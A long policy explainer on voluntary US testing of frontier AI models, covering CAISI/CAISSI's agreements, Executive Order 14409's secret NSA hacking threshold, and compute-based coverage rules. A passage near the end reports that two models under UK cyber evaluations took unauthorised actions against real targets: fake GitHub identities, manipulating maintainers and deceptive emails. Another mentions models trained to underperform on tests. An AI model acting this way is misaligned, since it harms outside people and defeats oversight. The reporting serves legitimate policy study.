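# Voluntary AI testing in the United States: which systems and developers it should cover, and whether government or private evaluators should do it

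## How voluntary AI testing works in the United States

In voluntary AI testing, American developers of the most capable AI models let outsiders test those models, often before release, although no federal law requires it. These testers are mainly a federal testing centre and a handful of private organisations. They look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. They also look for gaps in the safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities. The developer then decides what to do about the findings.

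The models at issue are frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer. The basic reason for testing them is that their developers cannot list in advance everything they might do. There is no single agreed legal definition of a frontier model, which matters when deciding which models a testing scheme should cover.

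### Evaluations, audits and standards

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One recent benchmark, DualChem, tests how AI models handle chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. The company Scale AI developed it in partnership with the government's testing centre and published it in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts put together 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and that PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale then ran roughly 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. The models often rated a question's danger differently from the experts, and they usually answered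 even the questions they identified as potentially harmful.

The accuracy score measures capability, while the answers to risky questions show how well the safeguards work. Testers have to keep these apart. If a model refuses a question about nerve agents, they cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it, so to measure capability they want a version of the model without the refusals. They also want questions the model has not seen before. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale holds back the DualChem data because models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them.

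Even a well-kept benchmark only scores the model's answers. Officials want to know the "uplift", or how much further a person gets with the model than without it. A model that is right half the time could help a novice a great deal, or hardly at all if it fails on the one step the novice cannot do. How to measure uplift is still unsettled, and the government's testing centre has a draft on the subject, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, open for public comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST, which houses the centre.

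An audit checks whether a developer's controls work and whether its claims are true. For example, an auditor might check whether the company ran the safety tests it reported, or who inside it can overrule a decision to hold a model back. An audit may include evaluations, but it also covers records, staff and procedures. An auditor therefore needs access to the company, whereas an evaluator can do a lot with access to the model alone. The government's testing agreements are about evaluations. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary pact between President Trump and six AI companies, covers audits, internal controls and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

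A technical standard is a written specification, agreed on by specialists, for how to do or measure something. In the United States, most standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes them binding. Evaluators need standards because two teams that measure hacking skill in different ways will get scores that can't be compared. Auditors need them even more, because without a standard they can only compare a company's conduct with its own promises.

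### What "voluntary" means

Federal law does not require developers to contact the testing centre or get a licence before releasing a model. If a developer does take part and the testers find something alarming, it may still release the model. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the earliest testing agreements as memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding.

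The Trump administration has been explicit about keeping testing voluntary. In June 2026 the president issued Executive Order 14409, which calls for a separate framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). That clause restrains officials acting under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would instead write testing agreements into statute, for risks to economic as well as national security, and leave companies free to decline them.

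The federal government is a large customer for AI, so companies that want its business have a reason to cooperate with testing apart from the memoranda. NIST lists an agreement between the testing centre and the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, to support evaluations during procurement. The centre can test open-weight models after release without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. In 2026 it assessed several such models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

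### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Voluntary AI testing in the United States grew out of commitments that seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. According to SC Magazine's summary, they agreed to put safety and security first when developing and releasing models, share information on managing risks with government, academia and each other, and tell the public about their models' capabilities and limitations. The companies also agreed to security testing before release, with independent experts doing part of it.

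The government had no office for that kind of work until it set up the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. The institute was placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that has worked on measurement science and technical standards for more than 120 years. This gave the institute people who know how to design careful tests, but because NIST is not a regulator, the institute had no power to require anyone to take them.

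President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute remained. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". Nextgov, in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), took the change as a sign of an approach that puts innovation first. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw mostly continuity and welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

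Both readings are partly right. Testing continued in the same agency, but the institute's task changed. In 2024, NIST had described it as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced AI across a range of areas. Lutnick limited those risks to national security and added the tasks of assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

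The third name came out of a dispute over vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that outdoes human minds, so the official term is easy to misread. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order's term covers exactly what US law already calls artificial intelligence, meaning machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The law firm Wiley Rein adds in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording for now, while the president's science adviser drafts a new legal definition.

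NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The agency last revised it the day after the order. By 28 October, when FedScoop called it "recently renamed", CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Usage is mixed elsewhere. In December, Giella found both terms on the websites of several federal departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

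### What CAISSI is supposed to do

The center has kept nearly the same mandate under its third name. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches the Commerce Department's list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. It writes guidelines for measuring and improving security, helps companies develop voluntary standards, and signs voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators. It assesses American and adversary systems, and checks the adversary systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. It also works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests.

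The centre's mandate to lead evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security has two limits. The evaluations are to be "unclassified", and they are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The evaluations that CAISI leads are unclassified, which limits them because some of the most useful knowledge about weapons and hacking is secret. Testers who may not use that knowledge can ask a model only about things that are already more or less public. But CAISI also coordinates with agencies that hold classified information, and its recent agreements allow testing in classified settings.

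NIST does not define "demonstrable" on the page. A demonstrable risk is most naturally read as one that a tester can show in an experiment now, rather than one predicted for a later, more capable system. On that reading, the mandate clearly covers a model that writes working attack code. The risk that future models might escape human control is at best a borderline case until a test shows some sign of that behaviour. The words "such as" leave the list of risks open, so the centre has some room to decide what belongs on it.

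CAISI's mandate gives it no power to delay a release, issue a binding verdict or compel a developer to hand over a model. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

### What the testing agreements give the government

The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, came on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The two institutes later jointly tested a model before its release.

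Testing is most valuable when evaluators get access to a model before it reaches customers or the public. This is called pre-deployment testing, and it gives the developer time to fix a weakness while few people can exploit it. Testers can still find problems after release, but by then other people with access to the model can find them too.

On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is more specific about access than the 2024 announcement:

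- The government may evaluate models before the public can use them, and go on assessing them afterwards.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what the model is capable of underneath its refusals.
- Evaluators from across the government may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies that CAISI convenes.
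- The agreements support testing in classified environments.

NIST said in the same announcement that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directions. MeriTalk identifies these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Across both rounds, the centre has announced testing agreements with five frontier developers.

By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The figure shows that companies do hand over models for testing. It is hard to conclude much more from it, because NIST did not break the total down by developer or say how many of the tests came before release. The announcement also does not mention a minimum time for testing or a rule for which new models a company must offer. "Frequently" is vague too, since a developer that supplied an unguarded version of one model and withheld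 it for the next would still fit that description.

NIST mentions three uses for the results: sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear picture of what AI can do. In practice, the developer provides access, the evaluators run their tests, and the findings go to the developer and to officials. The company decides whether to fix any problems. Even if it does nothing, officials learn what a model can do before the public gets it and can start preparing their own defences.

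### The private evaluators

Private evaluators are organisations outside both the developer and the government that test models or audit developers. They have no official powers, so they too depend on companies for access. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete without human help. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, tests whether models deceive their users or developers and whether they pursue aims of their own. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that opened in 2024, builds publicly available tools for examining how models behave and what goes on inside them.

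Some private organisations already work with the government. Scale worked on DualChem under a cooperative research agreement from February 2025, and NIST lists another such agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit.

### Main steps, 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110. The US AI Safety Institute follows, at NIST.
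- 29 August 2024: The institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department turns the institute into CAISI.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces this change of course to April, when Anthropic limited the release of a model, Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws.
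- 3 August 2026: A White House official announces that the voluntary hacking tests are final, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the order on the term "Super Intelligence" and, with six company leaders, the accord. Its voluntary standards include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).
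- October 2026: CAISI is now CAISSI, and publishes its first benchmark with Scale.
- December 2026: CAISSI's draft on measuring uplift is open for comment.

### The two disputes

Many supporters of outside testing disagree about what it should cover. A scheme could select models by the capabilities they show in tests, the amount of computing used to train them, or the size of the company that developed them, and each rule covers some developers that the others miss. Its designers would also have to decide how to treat models that a company uses only in-house, models that anyone can download, foreign models, and products that other firms build on a model.

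The other disagreement is over who should do the testing. Government agencies could do it themselves, leave it to independent private evaluators, or set rules for private testers to follow. Fenkell leans towards dividing the work. He told FedScoop that companies like his can build the tests, but the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale sells testing, so it has an interest in that answer. The choice of tester also depends partly on how much the scheme covers. A government centre may be able to test a few models for hacking and weapons risks, but covering every large developer and its products would require many more testers than the centre's present agreements call for.

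## Covering only models with dangerous capabilities

The narrowest approach is a capability threshold, which covers a model once tests show that it can do certain dangerous things, regardless of who built it or how much its training cost. Executive Order 14409 applies this approach only to hacking. It classifies a model as a "covered frontier model" if its hacking ability passes a set level, and it invites the developers of such models to show them to the government early.

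### What section 3 of the order does

Most of the order concerns the government's own computer defences. Section 3 covers testing, and gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a test and a framework for using it. The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security led the work and had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

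The officials' first job was to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see the assessment of its own model.

They then had to use that process to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The White House text does not specify a number, a list of tasks or how skilled a model must be.

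The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the "determination". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian agency that defends federal networks, along with other Defense Department officials as appropriate, but none of them has a veto. Read strictly, the loosely worded sentence has the director determine only where the threshold lies, but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean that the director also decides which models have crossed it. That reading fits the rest of the section better, because developers can ask for a ruling on a particular model.

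The framework itself is voluntary, and the officials had to design it with developers. It lets a developer do three things:

- Ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as a covered frontier model.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply.
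- Work with the government to choose those trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The order's 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, and the section sets no date for public release. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

The section ends with the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. Under a separate provision at the end of the order, the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot rely on the order to sue.

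### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American developer is training a model that it hopes to release in mid-2027, and the government takes all the time the order allows. The dates below are invented.

| Date | Step | What the order fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The developer asks for a determination on the unfinished model | Developers can ask during development | Which office answers, what it needs to see, how long it may take |
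| 1 March | The NSA director finds that the model passes the threshold | Who decides, and whom the director must consult | Where the threshold lies, whether the developer sees its result, any appeal |
| 5 April | The government gets access | A maximum of 30 days, with protections for the developer's secrets | Which version of the model, who tests it, what they look for |
| 5 May | Trusted partners get access | The government's turn comes first, and both sides choose the partners | Who qualifies, how many, what happens if the two sides disagree |
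| 2 June | The public gets access | Section 3 authorizes no licence or approval requirement | How long partners have the model first, what follows from a bad result |

The whole process takes about four months, and the order fixes only the 30 days in the middle. A slow answer in February could delay the developer more than the review itself. Training continues, so the model will also have changed by April, and the order has no rule on whether the March determination still applies to the finished version.

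Something like the last two steps has already happened. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, it first gave the model to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The public got the model 13 days later, on 9 July. Officials had not yet finished the framework. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites the episode as evidence that companies cannot really refuse. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the restricted release "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. The episode suggests that the partner stage, which the order leaves open, can delay a release by weeks.

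### How the order came about

The order grew out of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), the model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic therefore shared a preview with 150 key players in cyber defence, hoping they could patch the flaws before attackers found them. The order replaces that improvised arrangement with a set procedure for giving defenders early access.

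IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that the administration was split into three camps over how far to go. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, prioritized innovation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos because he feared foreign adversaries would turn them into weapons. Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look, which is close to what the order now provides.

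The draft ready in May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, according to a leaked copy reported in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. On 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It called the event off about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on flights. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe a call that morning in which Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the postponement. Trump told reporters that he did not want to do anything to get in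 the way of America's lead over China.

Trump also faced pressure from the other side. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures aligned with Trump's movement had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Kevin Hassett, head of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models the way the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines.

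The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter window and with keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. He also secured agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models. The order also brought in NIST, which the first draft had left out, according to Defense One (2026). The no-licensing clause was probably not a late concession. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes it as an addition to the May draft, but Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted its exact words from the leaked draft a week before the signing.

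The shorter window matters to developers. In the example above, a 90-day review starting on 5 April would have kept the model from trusted partners until 4 July. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that 90 days is longer than a product cycle, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying releases. They can do so only if the government's review runs alongside checks the developer would do anyway. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, was more cautious and advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

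### The unpublished framework

The administration says it met its deadline. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the framework the next day with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been working largely from memory.

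Outsiders know of the framework's contents through unnamed people who attended or heard about those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, gives the fullest account. It reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose trained parameters the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several offices review the models, which are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

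Axios reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but does not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, suggests that the rule refers to the developer's own staff. If so, a company would lose some use of its best model for up to a month, a much bigger sacrifice than lending the government a copy.

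The request for nearly finished models is also in tension with the order's offer of a ruling during development. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but a developer that waits until then learns late whether the 30 days apply and has less time to fix what the testers find.

The order does not require this much secrecy. It classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios reported that the threshold is classified too, although the order does not say so explicitly. A threshold stated as a score on a secret test would be hard to publish in any useful form. The order does not classify the framework. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

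The White House had not published the framework when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September, or by 13 October, the date of Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* lists what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. Even companies taking part were unsure. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, people familiar with the talks said they still did not know how to engage the government, who would review the models or how to define a covered frontier model, and one summed up the official definition as "you know what I mean".

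It is also unclear how much testing the framework has produced. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to the leading developers but did not disclose whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

### The case for a narrow test

A capability threshold is based on the dangers officials are worried about. It would cover a ten-person company's model that can break into a bank, but not a giant company's huge model that translates novels. A threshold also suits hacking better than most dangers, because the results are relatively objective. As Just Security argues, a model either exploits an existing software flaw or it doesn't. It is much harder to establish whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, since nobody can run the full experiment.

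Early warning is also unusually useful against hacking. If testers find that a model can exploit a flaw in common software, the software's maker can fix the flaw before the model is widely available. The order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate these repairs. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A month's head start is useful if defenders can issue patches in that time, but it would help less against a danger that has no quick fix.

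The narrow scope also reduces the burden on companies and the government. Most AI companies build nothing close to the threshold, and sources told Axios that many with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. Those companies would avoid the paperwork and waiting time. The government benefits because good testers are scarce and can examine each model properly if they have only a few. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, doubted whether CAISI had the resources to review every model that might be awaiting review in a 90-day window.

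Developers who know a test's tasks can train a model to do well on them, or to do badly if a high score brings extra scrutiny. If the threshold were public, a company could also tune its model to score just below it. Keeping the tasks secret makes both harder and avoids giving attackers a list of the hacking problems that the NSA considers most serious. No one has documented a developer gaming the government's cyber tests, so secrecy is a precaution against gaming. Its protection is limited, because a developer learns something about where the threshold is from each ruling it receives.

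### Objections to an undefined and secret threshold

Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to lawmakers in July that the order leaves its central term undefined. In August, the reported framework replaced that term with two undefined ones. Until then, defenders of the order could fairly reply that a definition fixed in June 2026 would soon be out of date, and that it made sense to leave the details to specialists with a 60-day deadline.

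It may also have changed the rule. An absolute threshold covers any model that can do a certain amount of damage, whereas "state-of-the-art" depends on what other companies have built. Suppose that in 2027 a second-tier developer matches what Mythos could do in April 2026. Its model would find the same kinds of flaws, but by then it might be well behind the leaders and so fall outside the framework. That result has some merit, since defenders will have had similar models for a year and patched many flaws. But the rule would no longer cover every dangerous model, whoever makes it.

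Developers also complain that they cannot plan around a secret threshold. The order lets them ask about a model early, which may be enough for the leading companies, since they already talk to officials and can assume that their best models qualify. A company just behind them may not know whether its next model will qualify, and may not have attended the August briefings. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer for review because they know too little about it. One of the best arguments for the narrow rule is that it spares small firms from testing, but the secrecy weakens that argument because firms near the threshold have to guess whether their models qualify. Nolan found that smaller and open-source developers also worried that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models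 from the big companies.

Critics with very different politics have attacked the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework" whose criteria the public cannot examine. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling".

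The risk that developers will game the tests is a reason to hide the test questions, and perhaps the exact passing score, but not which office a developer should contact, how long a ruling takes, how testers will protect the model or what kind of ability the threshold is meant to capture. The government could describe that ability in a sentence, such as "can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without expert help," and keep every task secret.

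### Objections to the NSA's role and the choice of partners

Under the order, the NSA director sets the standard and then judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch mistakes, and proposes adding independent assessors. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, makes a related complaint on behalf of developers, writing that a company can refuse to hand over its model but "can't decline the label."

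The best argument for having the NSA set the threshold is that it knows how real attacks on protected networks work. Much of that knowledge is secret, so an outside body might set a worse threshold. The director must also consult several other officials, and under the order, the label by itself doesn't require a developer to do anything. But consulting officials is a weak check when they can't block a decision or publish their disagreement.

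The NSA also has its own uses for these models. Kosiba said in August, "We want access to all the models". Defense One noted that "access" might mean testing the models or using them in the agency's work. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff. An agency that wants as many models as it can get has a reason to set a low threshold. There is no evidence that the NSA has done so, but with a classified threshold, outsiders would have no way to tell.

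The choice of trusted partners raises similar problems. Early access to a powerful model is valuable for both business and defence, but the order gives only a purpose for the partners and no criteria for choosing them. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that this lets officials favour some companies over others, and that companies left out may be less prepared for new attacks, but they think the security benefit is worth it. The Center for American Progress is more worried, and imagines an administration secretly giving one political party's committee a new model before an election while refusing it to the other. That would be hard to defend publicly, since the order's stated purpose is to secure critical infrastructure, but the public might never learn of it. As of August, it was unclear even whether foreign governments could qualify as partners.

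As a modest remedy, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water utility or a maker of widely used software might then qualify. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the secret tests, so the usual reason for secrecy does not apply.

### Objections to testing only for hacking

Even a perfect cyber test would miss other dangers. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as the Center for American Progress summarises it, divides the risks of the most capable models into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Misuse includes chemical and biological attacks as well as hacking, and malfunctions include the loss of human control over a system. The order's threshold covers only hacking. A model trained on biological data might help someone make a dangerous virus yet fall well below the threshold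 because it cannot hack anything.

Supporters propose starting with the dangers that can be measured well and adding others as the tests improve. This fits Just Security's view that benchmarks are furthest along in cybersecurity. Supporters also argue that the order is not the only scheme. CAISI had announced testing agreements with five developers by May 2026, and its mandate includes biological and chemical risks, so those companies' models may get some testing for them anyway. However, those agreements have no threshold that brings in new companies, so a sixth developer with a model that has worrying biological capabilities would fall outside both schemes. The reported framework's phrase "national security risks" could cover biology, but without a definition, outsiders can't tell whether it does.

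Loss of control is the harder gap, because capability tests measure what a model can do when asked, and the worry is what it does unasked. In July, during cybersecurity evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, manipulated the people who maintain real projects and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers still did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets. Officials could have learned from a high score on the NSA's benchmark that such models were skilled enough to do this, but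 not that they would try.

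## Covering developers by training compute or company size

The NSA can run its hacking benchmark only on a model that already exists, at least in part. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have instead written coverage rules that need no test and depend on how much computing power a developer uses to train a model, how much money the company makes, or both. A developer can work out most of this before training starts.

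Training compute is counted in operations, each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

### The definitions in three laws

All three laws impose duties, but a voluntary scheme could still use their definitions to decide which developers to invite.

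California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has three definitions that build on one another. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they are:

- **Frontier model:** a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.
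- **Frontier developer:** a person or company that has trained such a model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing.
- **Large frontier developer:** a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

A developer that meets only the compute threshold has light duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new frontier model and reporting serious safety incidents. A large frontier developer, which also exceeds a revenue threshold, must in addition publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its assessments. Legislative analysts at the California Assembly described the revenue threshold as a way to avoid overburdening startups. Lawmakers later raised it from $100 million to $500 million.

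New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, adopts California's definition of a frontier model. It also defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, again with a $500 million threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

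The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold at a tenth of California's and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's law provides for neither, so it does not cover a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, however capable it is.

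### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. *Scaling laws as governance clocks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 operations.

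Many newer models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only the active ones. Take a model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about seven times the European threshold and a little under three-quarters of the Californian one. A model with the same number of parameters would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

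### What reinforcement learning adds

The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts and learning from them both use computing.

Suppose the model above generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on all of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six.

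| What the developer counts | Added operations | Running total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Learning from the attempts | 2.4 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing the attempts | 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |

Whether California's threshold covers this model depends on the last row. SB 53 requires developers to count the computing used for reinforcement learning, but it does not specify whether that includes generating attempts at answers, including attempts the developer discards, or running a second model to grade them. Reinforcement learning can also continue through several versions of a model, so a developer near the threshold may not know its final total until late in the process.

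A voluntary scheme could settle most of this by publishing a rule for counting training compute. The rule should include reinforcement learning, even though leaving it out would be simpler, because much of the recent progress seems to come from it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of general capability grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the industry's turn to reinforcement learning.

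### The case for deciding before any test

The main advantage of a compute threshold is certainty. A developer planning a training run can calculate the run's compute in a minute and, unless the result is close to the threshold, know months ahead whether testers will want to examine the model. It can't do that with the classified hacking threshold. The calculation also takes almost no work, so scarce testers can spend their time examining models instead of working out which ones to examine. A developer could misreport its compute, but it can't lower the figure by training the model to do badly on a test.

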